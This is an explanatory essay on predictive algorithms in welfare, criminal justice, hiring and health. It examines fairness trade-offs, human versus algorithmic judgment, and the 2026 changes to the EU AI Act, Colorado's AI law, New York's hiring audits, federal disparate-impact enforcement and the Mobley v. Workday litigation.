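| The training data don't match the place of use | Violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common in some places as in one bail tool's training data |
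| Some outcomes are hard to predict | A hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did much worse in an outside test than its maker had claimed |
| Technical changes can't remove every disparity | Fairness measures conflict when base rates differ |
| Proper appeals reduce the savings | Explaining a complex model and reviewing complaints takes staff time |
| People adapt to the system | Candidates fill their résumés with words from the job advertisement |

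Even a perfect prediction may not identify the people a decision would help most. Suppose a college can offer support to one of two students. The first has a 90% chance of leaving because she is moving to another city, and support would reduce this only to 88%. The second has a 50% chance because he is struggling with maths, and tutoring would reduce it to 20%. If the college chose by predicted risk, it would support the first student, although the second would benefit far more. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, therefore recommend evaluating predictive systems as interventions and measuring how they change people's lives.

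Wang and colleagues conclude that predictive optimization should be presumed illegitimate unless the deployer shows otherwise, and they provide 27 questions for the deployer to answer. They require less justification when the consequences are mild, when people can go elsewhere, or when the system offers an opportunity instead of imposing a burden. For example, they have little objection to a travel agency that predicts who might want a holiday and sends them advertisements.

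The evidence for the presumption is weaker than the list of seven flaws suggests. The researchers chose the eight systems partly for their severe consequences, so they may not represent predictive systems in general. For 34 of the 56 combinations of system and flaw, the evidence was only partial or circumstantial, and it sometimes came from similar products. This was often because companies had published little. That is a good reason to demand more information, but it doesn't show that their products fail.

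Still, putting the burden of proof on the deployer seems right for serious decisions, because the deployer, unlike a welfare applicant, has the data and can run a pilot. Smart Check falls outside the strict definition because it predicted which applications investigators would find suspicious, not what applicants would do. But most of the 27 questions would have been worth asking about it, particularly those about mismatched data.

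Dutch organisations disagree about whether welfare checks should use algorithms. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) says that risk profiling harms rights such as privacy, social security and the presumption of innocence, and that secrecy leaves people powerless to challenge it. According to the Pulitzer Center account, Amnesty thinks governments shouldn't use AI for such decisions at all. In Algorithm Audit's *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (2023), an expert committee would allow cities, under strict conditions, to use algorithms to choose which welfare recipients to re-examine. The committee considers the purpose of the re-examination central to deciding which characteristics a city may use.

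The committee's approach doesn't rule out an algorithm that benefits applicants. De Zwart suggested that Amsterdam could look for people who are entitled to welfare but haven't claimed it. A false positive would then lead to an unnecessary letter instead of an investigation, although the city would still have to search through people's personal data.

### What fairness pressure has repaired

Narayanan acknowledges several cases in which pointing out disparities led to change, which suggests that statistical fairness is not always a distraction. Facebook changed how it delivers advertisements, Amazon abandoned its résumé screener, and British police changed a custody tool that had raised concerns about flagging people from poorer neighbourhoods. He credits much of this to public scrutiny and actual or threatened legal action.

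Wang and colleagues report that Oregon abandoned a tool for screening child abuse reports after critics found racial bias in a similar tool in Pennsylvania. The maker of the American care algorithm began working with researchers on a less biased version. These changes were more than public relations, because they affected products or agencies that made decisions about people.

They also show that evidence of bias can stop a system when a more fundamental objection does not. Amsterdam continued with Smart Check after the Participation Council objected on grounds of rights, but stopped when the pilot showed a disparity. Groot Wassink later told the city council that it would have been very difficult to justify a pilot with "enormous bias". Critics who want a government to abandon a system therefore have a practical reason to measure its errors, even if they would oppose it regardless of the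 results.

Fairness analysis has clearly changed some systems, but there is little direct evidence about how often it has improved people's lives. Oregon's decision doesn't show whether its staff now treat families more fairly, and changing a police tool doesn't necessarily change who goes to jail. Organisations also rarely publish comparisons of outcomes before and after a repair.

### Are human deciders any better?

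Rejecting a flawed model helps people only if the alternative is better. Amsterdam cancelled a model partly because of bias but continued to rely on caseworkers who were biased too. Jiahao Chen, a consultant who audits AI systems, asked afterwards why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff.

In criminal justice, judges' decisions without AI can be very bad. The economist Mullainathan describes a system in which different judges treat similar defendants very differently, and the same judge varies from day to day. Judges also release many high-risk people while jailing many low-risk ones.

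In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) estimated how much better an algorithm could do than judges at deciding whom to release before trial. In simulations, the algorithm reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced the number of people in jail by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. It could achieve such gains while also reducing racial disparities.

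Estimating this was difficult because nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if judges had released them. If a judge jails a defendant who threatens someone in court, the algorithm's data don't include the threat, so it may rate him as low risk based on calmer defendants with the same criminal record. Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with this partly by comparing judges. Courts assigned cases almost at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants, and those whom only the lenient judges released gave some evidence of what jailed defendants might have done.

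The result is a serious objection to simply banning prediction and leaving the decision to judges. If the estimates are even roughly right, current practice jails many people who could safely go home. But the study simulated a policy in which the algorithm decides, while real courts usually give judges a score that they can ignore. When Kentucky required judges to consider risk scores, the benefits were much smaller than such a simulation would suggest.

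Other comparisons have been less favourable to algorithms. In an experiment by Dressel and Farid, 400 people recruited online read short descriptions of real defendants and predicted whether they would reoffend within two years. They were right 62% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, a later paper, describes this experiment and repeats it with other data. There, algorithms did better than people, and by a wider margin when participants didn't learn after each case whether they had been right. Judges seldom get such immediate feedback, so the original experiment probably made human judgment look better than it is in court.

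Narayanan cites a study in which 10% of judges outperformed an algorithm's predictions when they overrode it, apparently because they used information it didn't have. Judges also sometimes override a risk score for moral reasons, such as thinking a young defendant is less to blame. An accuracy test would count some of those decisions as mistakes, even when the judge knowingly accepted a higher risk.

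A deployer also has more than two options. Wang and colleagues suggest simpler rules that people can understand and challenge, or a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard. A lottery could work well for research grants, where it is hard to predict which project will succeed, but it would be a bad way to set bail. Courts could also do more to help defendants attend their hearings, which might avoid some decisions about whom to jail.

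The human baseline can therefore justify using an imperfect model in some cases, but a slight improvement on current practice is not always enough. If caseworkers wrongly investigate 30% of honest applicants and a model would reduce this to 25%, the city should still ask whether accepting documents by email or giving caseworkers more time would reduce it to 15%. The comparison is also incomplete if applicants can explain themselves to a caseworker but not to the model, even if the model makes fewer initial mistakes.

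### Equality that makes people worse off

Some people who accept the case for algorithms worry that trying to make them fair will lead to levelling down, as when a benefits office wrongly flags more citizens to match its treatment of migrants. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023), argue that many common fairness measures encourage this because they depend only on how a good is distributed between groups.

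Suppose a hospital's model misses cancers more often in group B than in group A. Each group has 100 people with cancer, and the hospital has three options.

| Option | Missed in group A | Missed in group B | Gap | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the model | 10 | 30 | 20 | 40 |
| Make the model less accurate for group A | 30 | 30 | 0 | 60 |
| Give group B a second scan | 10 | 15 | 5 | 25 |

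The second option has the smallest gap, but it would delay treatment for 20 people in group A without finding any more cancers in group B. The third option leaves a small gap, but it finds 15 more cancers in group B and leaves group A no worse off. Nobody who cared about group B's patients would prefer the second option, although an automated search for the smallest gap would choose it.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell say that levelling down conflicts with the field's own aim of improving outcomes for disadvantaged groups. They also found that fairness researchers don't do the measurement and reporting needed to justify it. They propose focusing on harms instead. In the hospital example, this could mean deciding how many missed cancers are acceptable in any group, then spending money where the model exceeds that limit.

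The levelling-down objection doesn't apply every time one group loses something. If a care programme has 100 places and the hospital gives ten of them to sicker Black patients instead of healthier white ones, the Black patients gain places that the white patients would have had. This may be fair or unfair, but it isn't levelling down. The case for making a system less accurate for one group is also stronger if the accuracy came from an intrusive practice that the deployer should never have used, such as collecting details of people's relationships.

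Amsterdam's fairness measure had the same weakness as the gap in the cancer example. The city could have met its goal of spreading wrongful investigations evenly by wrongly investigating more people with Western nationalities. Its separate goal of reducing the total number of investigations protected against this, but Smart Check missed that goal too. A deployer that changes a model to make it fairer should therefore report how many people in each group the change helped or harmed, along with the remaining gap.

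## What do laws demand, and of which uses?

Lawmakers who want organisations to check for bias can require checks in advance or hold organisations responsible afterwards. Some laws list the uses in which a mistake does serious damage, such as lending, and impose special duties on anyone who builds or runs a system for them. Under such a law, a bank has to examine its model before using it to refuse anyone a loan. Other laws let the bank choose its own methods but allow a refused applicant to sue if the results are discriminatory.

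A law that lists high-risk uses can protect people before anyone is hurt, but lawmakers have to predict which uses will be dangerous. A law that judges decisions by their results covers every method, including human judgment, but it works only if somebody notices a pattern in those results. The European Union relies mainly on a list, while American federal law has included a results-based test since 1971, and both approaches were weakened in 2026.

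### The European list

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. Annex III of the Act lists "high-risk" uses in eight areas:

- biometrics, such as searching for a face in a database;
- critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water;
- education, including admissions and grading;
- employment, including hiring, promotion and dismissal;
- essential services, including public benefits, credit scores, and life and health insurance;
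- law enforcement;
- migration, asylum and border control;
- courts and elections.

Developers of these systems must use data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. They must look for biases that could lead to discrimination and take steps to prevent and correct them. They must also design the systems so that people can oversee them.

Some deployers also have to assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before they first use a system. They must describe who is likely to be affected, what harm could result, who will oversee the system and how people can complain. This duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scores or for life and health insurance. It doesn't apply to an ordinary private employer with a hiring tool. The Act doesn't specify a fairness measure or a maximum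 gap between groups, so two developers could choose conflicting measures and both comply.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley.

Legislators said they delayed the rules mainly because the technical standards explaining how to comply weren't ready and many countries hadn't set up the authorities to enforce them. Companies would have had to spend a lot of money without knowing whether they had done enough. This is a fair complaint about paperwork and certification, but a weaker reason to postpone testing for bias, because Amsterdam compared its model's errors between groups without any European standard.

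The delay also enlarges an exemption. A developer that lawfully puts a system on the market before the deadline can keep selling it without meeting the new requirements until the developer significantly changes the design. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could avoid them for years. Developers of language models change their products often, so many would lose the exemption sooner. Older systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

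Suppose Ana had stayed in Portugal and an agency there used a model like DWP's to check her benefit claim. The model would probably count as high-risk, and the agency would have to consider how it might harm groups such as older applicants. But if the agency started using it before December 2027 and didn't redesign it, Ana might have to wait until 2030 for that protection. Until then, she could rely on European data protection and equality law.

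One part of the amendment makes it easier to check systems for bias. European law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity and health, which an organisation may need to compare error rates across groups. The 2024 Act let developers of high-risk systems use such data to find and correct bias. The amendment extends this permission to deployers and to other AI systems, provided that the use is strictly necessary and has safeguards. EU legislators describe finding and correcting bias as a "substantial public interest".

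### Colorado's change of mind

In 2024, Colorado became the first American state to pass a comprehensive AI law. The law would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed its replacement, *Senate Bill 26-189*, on 14 May 2026, before the original law took effect.

| | 2024 Act | 2026 law |
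|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | A duty of reasonable care | No new duty, but existing discrimination laws apply |
| Impact assessments | Every year, and after major changes | None |
| Before a decision | Tell the person about the system | Tell the person, for which a prominent public notice is enough |
| After an unfavourable decision | Give reasons, a chance to correct data and an appeal | Explain the system's role within 30 days, and on request allow corrections and human review |
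| Start | 30 June 2026, after a delay | 1 January 2027 |

Businesses had objected to the 2024 Act's broad requirements for risk management and impact assessments, according to Lathrop GPM's *Colorado enacts new law regulating automated decision making technology*. Polis had reservations even when he signed the Act, partly because it regulated results regardless of intent. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement in April 2026. State senator Robert Rodriguez sponsored both the 2024 Act and its replacement.

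The best argument for the 2024 Act is that explanations can't replace a comparison between groups. Suppose a landlord's software rejects 20% of qualified white applicants and 40% of qualified Black applicants. Each rejected applicant might receive an accurate explanation that mentions a short credit history and still not learn about the gap, which an annual assessment could have found.

The new law has some strengths. It defines "meaningful" human review strictly. The reviewer must have training and the authority to change the decision, must consider the original evidence, and may not simply defer to the system. This fits the evidence that reviewers do best with independent information. Developers and deployers share liability for discrimination according to fault, and neither can use a contract to pass the cost of its own discrimination to the other. However, deployers have to offer human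 review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", which could become a large loophole.

DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that Colorado's law is still broader than similar rules in California, which also start in January 2027. California's rules cover only systems that substantially replace human decision-making, while Colorado's law covers any system that materially influences a decision.

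Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the new requirements, and until 2030 most offenders will get 60 days to fix a violation before facing a lawsuit. Legislators gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming it would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee.

The exemptions matter even more. The table compares how the European and Colorado laws would probably treat some of the uses discussed so far.

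| Use | EU AI Act | Colorado's 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Shortlisting job applicants | High-risk | Covered |
| Deciding on a mortgage | High-risk | Covered |
| Flagging benefit claims for fraud | Probably high-risk | Probably exempt, as fraud prevention |
| Choosing patients for extra care | High-risk if it determines access to a public service | Hospitals owe patients only a general notice |
| Searching police photographs for a face | High-risk | Not covered |
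| Predicting whether a defendant will reoffend | High-risk, or banned if based only on profiling | Not covered |

The Dutch tax authority, Rotterdam and Michigan all used their systems to look for fraud or false claims. Colorado's law might therefore have exempted the systems behind some of the worst harm on record. One reason for such an exemption is that explaining a fraud check in detail can help cheats avoid it. But an agency could tell people that software had flagged them, and have a human review their cases, without revealing how the score works.

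### New York's audits

New York City has required bias audits since July 2023. An employer that uses software to substantially assist or replace its own judgment in hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test the software every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates.

The auditor calculates an *impact ratio* for each sex, each racial group, and each combination of the two. Like the four-fifths rule, the ratio compares a group's selection rate with the highest group's rate, but the law doesn't set a minimum or require an employer to act on a low one. The law relies on embarrassment and the threat of a lawsuit, which work only if people can find the audits.

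New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated hiring software to publish bias audits and notify candidates. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. This doesn't establish that the other employers broke the law. Some may not use such software, and others may have decided that the law doesn't apply because their recruiters make enough of the decision. An outsider can't tell these employers from those that ignored the law.

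*AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, but the city has done little to enforce them. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies. The city had received only two complaints in two years, possibly because candidates didn't know that software had assessed them.

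### Judging results in federal law

American federal law has no equivalent of the European list. Its main tool against unintended discrimination comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a 1971 Supreme Court case. Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, had openly restricted Black workers to its lowest-paid department. When the Civil Rights Act made this illegal in 1965, the company began to require a high school diploma and two aptitude tests for better jobs. In North Carolina at the time, 34% of white men had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men.

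The company applied the same rule to everyone, and the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. But white employees hired before the rule were doing well in the better jobs without diplomas. The Supreme Court unanimously held that an employer can't use a requirement that disproportionately excludes Black applicants unless it is related to the job. Lawyers call this theory *disparate impact*, and Congress wrote it into the Civil Rights Act in 1991.

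A case has up to three stages. Suppose hiring software invites 30% of men and 18% of women to interviews. A rejected woman first has to show that the software caused the gap. The employer must then prove that the software's scores are job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even if the employer proves this, she can win by identifying a less discriminatory method that would meet its needs but that it refuses to adopt. A deployer that has already tested its system and considered alternatives is much better placed to defend itself.

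In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. He argued in the order that the theory creates a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever groups have different results. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) is the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department announced a legal opinion that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines are unconstitutional.

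The opinion doesn't reject disparate impact entirely, but it makes a case much harder to win. According to the Justice Department, an employer needs to show only that a practice is reasonable, is useful or helps serve a valid business purpose, while the person suing must always identify an equally effective alternative with a smaller gap between groups. The rejected woman might therefore have to design a better version of software she has never been allowed to examine.

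Opinions from the department's Office of Legal Counsel normally bind federal agencies, and the EEOC's chair welcomed this one. They don't bind courts, states or private citizens. Courts were never obliged to follow the EEOC's guidelines either, and the 1991 law remains in force unless Congress repeals it or the courts strike it down. Workers can still file a complaint with the EEOC, get permission to sue and take their employer to court, and they can also use state laws. But they can no longer expect the agency to investigate a disparate-impact complaint or sue on their behalf, so many people who can't afford a lawyer will probably give up.

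### Is it discriminatory to check results by race?

The department argues on constitutional grounds that disparate-impact rules cause the discrimination they are meant to prevent. An employer who can be sued over a racial gap has a reason to avoid one, and the easiest way may be to hire by race. Justice Antonin Scalia made a similar argument in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven had thrown out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because no Black candidates would have been promoted immediately. Firefighters who had studied for months and done well lost their chance at promotion. The Supreme Court held that discarding the results was itself racial discrimination, since the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate-impact case.

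The usual reply is that measuring a gap differs from deciding by race. Suppose an employer is choosing between two tests that predict job performance equally well. Test A would pass 50% of white applicants and 30% of Black applicants, while test B would pass 42% and 40%. If the employer chooses test B before anyone applies, it judges every applicant by the same rule. In *Ricci* the Court accepted that employers may consider how to design a fair test before they use it. The 1991 law forbids adjusting test scores or cutoffs by race or sex, so employers may not give each race its own pass mark.

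This reply doesn't fully answer the objection. At least 8 in every 100 white applicants would pass test A but fail test B, and the employer chose test B partly because of its racial results. Someone who thinks race should never influence an employer's choices will still object. But the applicants who lose out had no right to be given test A, which was no better at finding good workers. The objection is much stronger if test B is less accurate, or if the employer changes the rules after seeing who passed.

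The argument is therefore good against quotas and discarding results, but weak against comparing results between groups. A company that never compares groups can't find out whether its software has learned to penalise women's colleges, as Amazon's did. Even under the Justice Department's standard, a court has to compare groups to decide whether a practice caused a gap. The constitutional argument is also weaker outside race, because American courts give governments much more freedom to draw distinctions by age or disability.

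### Can the software company be responsible?

*Mobley v. Workday* is the leading test of these rules for AI hiring tools. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, says he made more than 100 unsuccessful job applications through Workday's software. He sued Workday instead of the employers, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. Workday replied that it only supplies software and that its customers decide whom to hire.

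In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed Mobley's case against Workday to continue. Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers' Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024) explains that discrimination law can apply to an employer's agents as well as to the employer. Lin found it plausible that employers had made Workday their agent by delegating part of their hiring to its software. In May 2025 she provisionally let other applicants aged 40 or over join the age claim, though Mobley had to meet only a "low bar", according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). More than 15,000 people have joined.

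Workday also argued that federal age discrimination law doesn't let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims. Lin rejected that argument in March 2026, as HR Dive reported, and in July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately.

Her ruling of 22 June 2026 goes furthest on a vendor's responsibility. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, explain that under California law a company acting as an employer's agent is directly liable for its own conduct. To hold Workday responsible, the applicants therefore don't have to prove that each employer broke the law. Because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters, the state's law can also protect applicants who live elsewhere.

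In these rulings, the judge has so far decided only that the applicants would have a valid claim if their allegations were true, not that Workday discriminated against anyone. Bussing plays down the March order for this reason in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*. A vendor that screens candidates for employers can no longer assume that a court will dismiss a discrimination case at the start, but it may still win at trial.

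Workday is trying to stop the applicants from suing as a group. In filings on 10 November, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), it argues that there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the 15,000 people. Employers choose whether to turn the features on. The applicants named 112 employers that had done so and nearly 500 that hadn't, and reported the same rejections or silence from both. Workday's argument is reasonable, because a rejection doesn't show that software caused it. Lin will hear the arguments on 9 March 2027.

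The applicants' expert didn't analyse age because the data Workday handed over don't include it. Workday has results from its own bias testing, but in June the court ruled that attorney-client privilege protects them, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Privilege may encourage companies to test their products, since they needn't fear creating evidence against themselves. But it also lets a vendor withhold what it knows about how its software treats older applicants, even from the thousands who go to court to find out.
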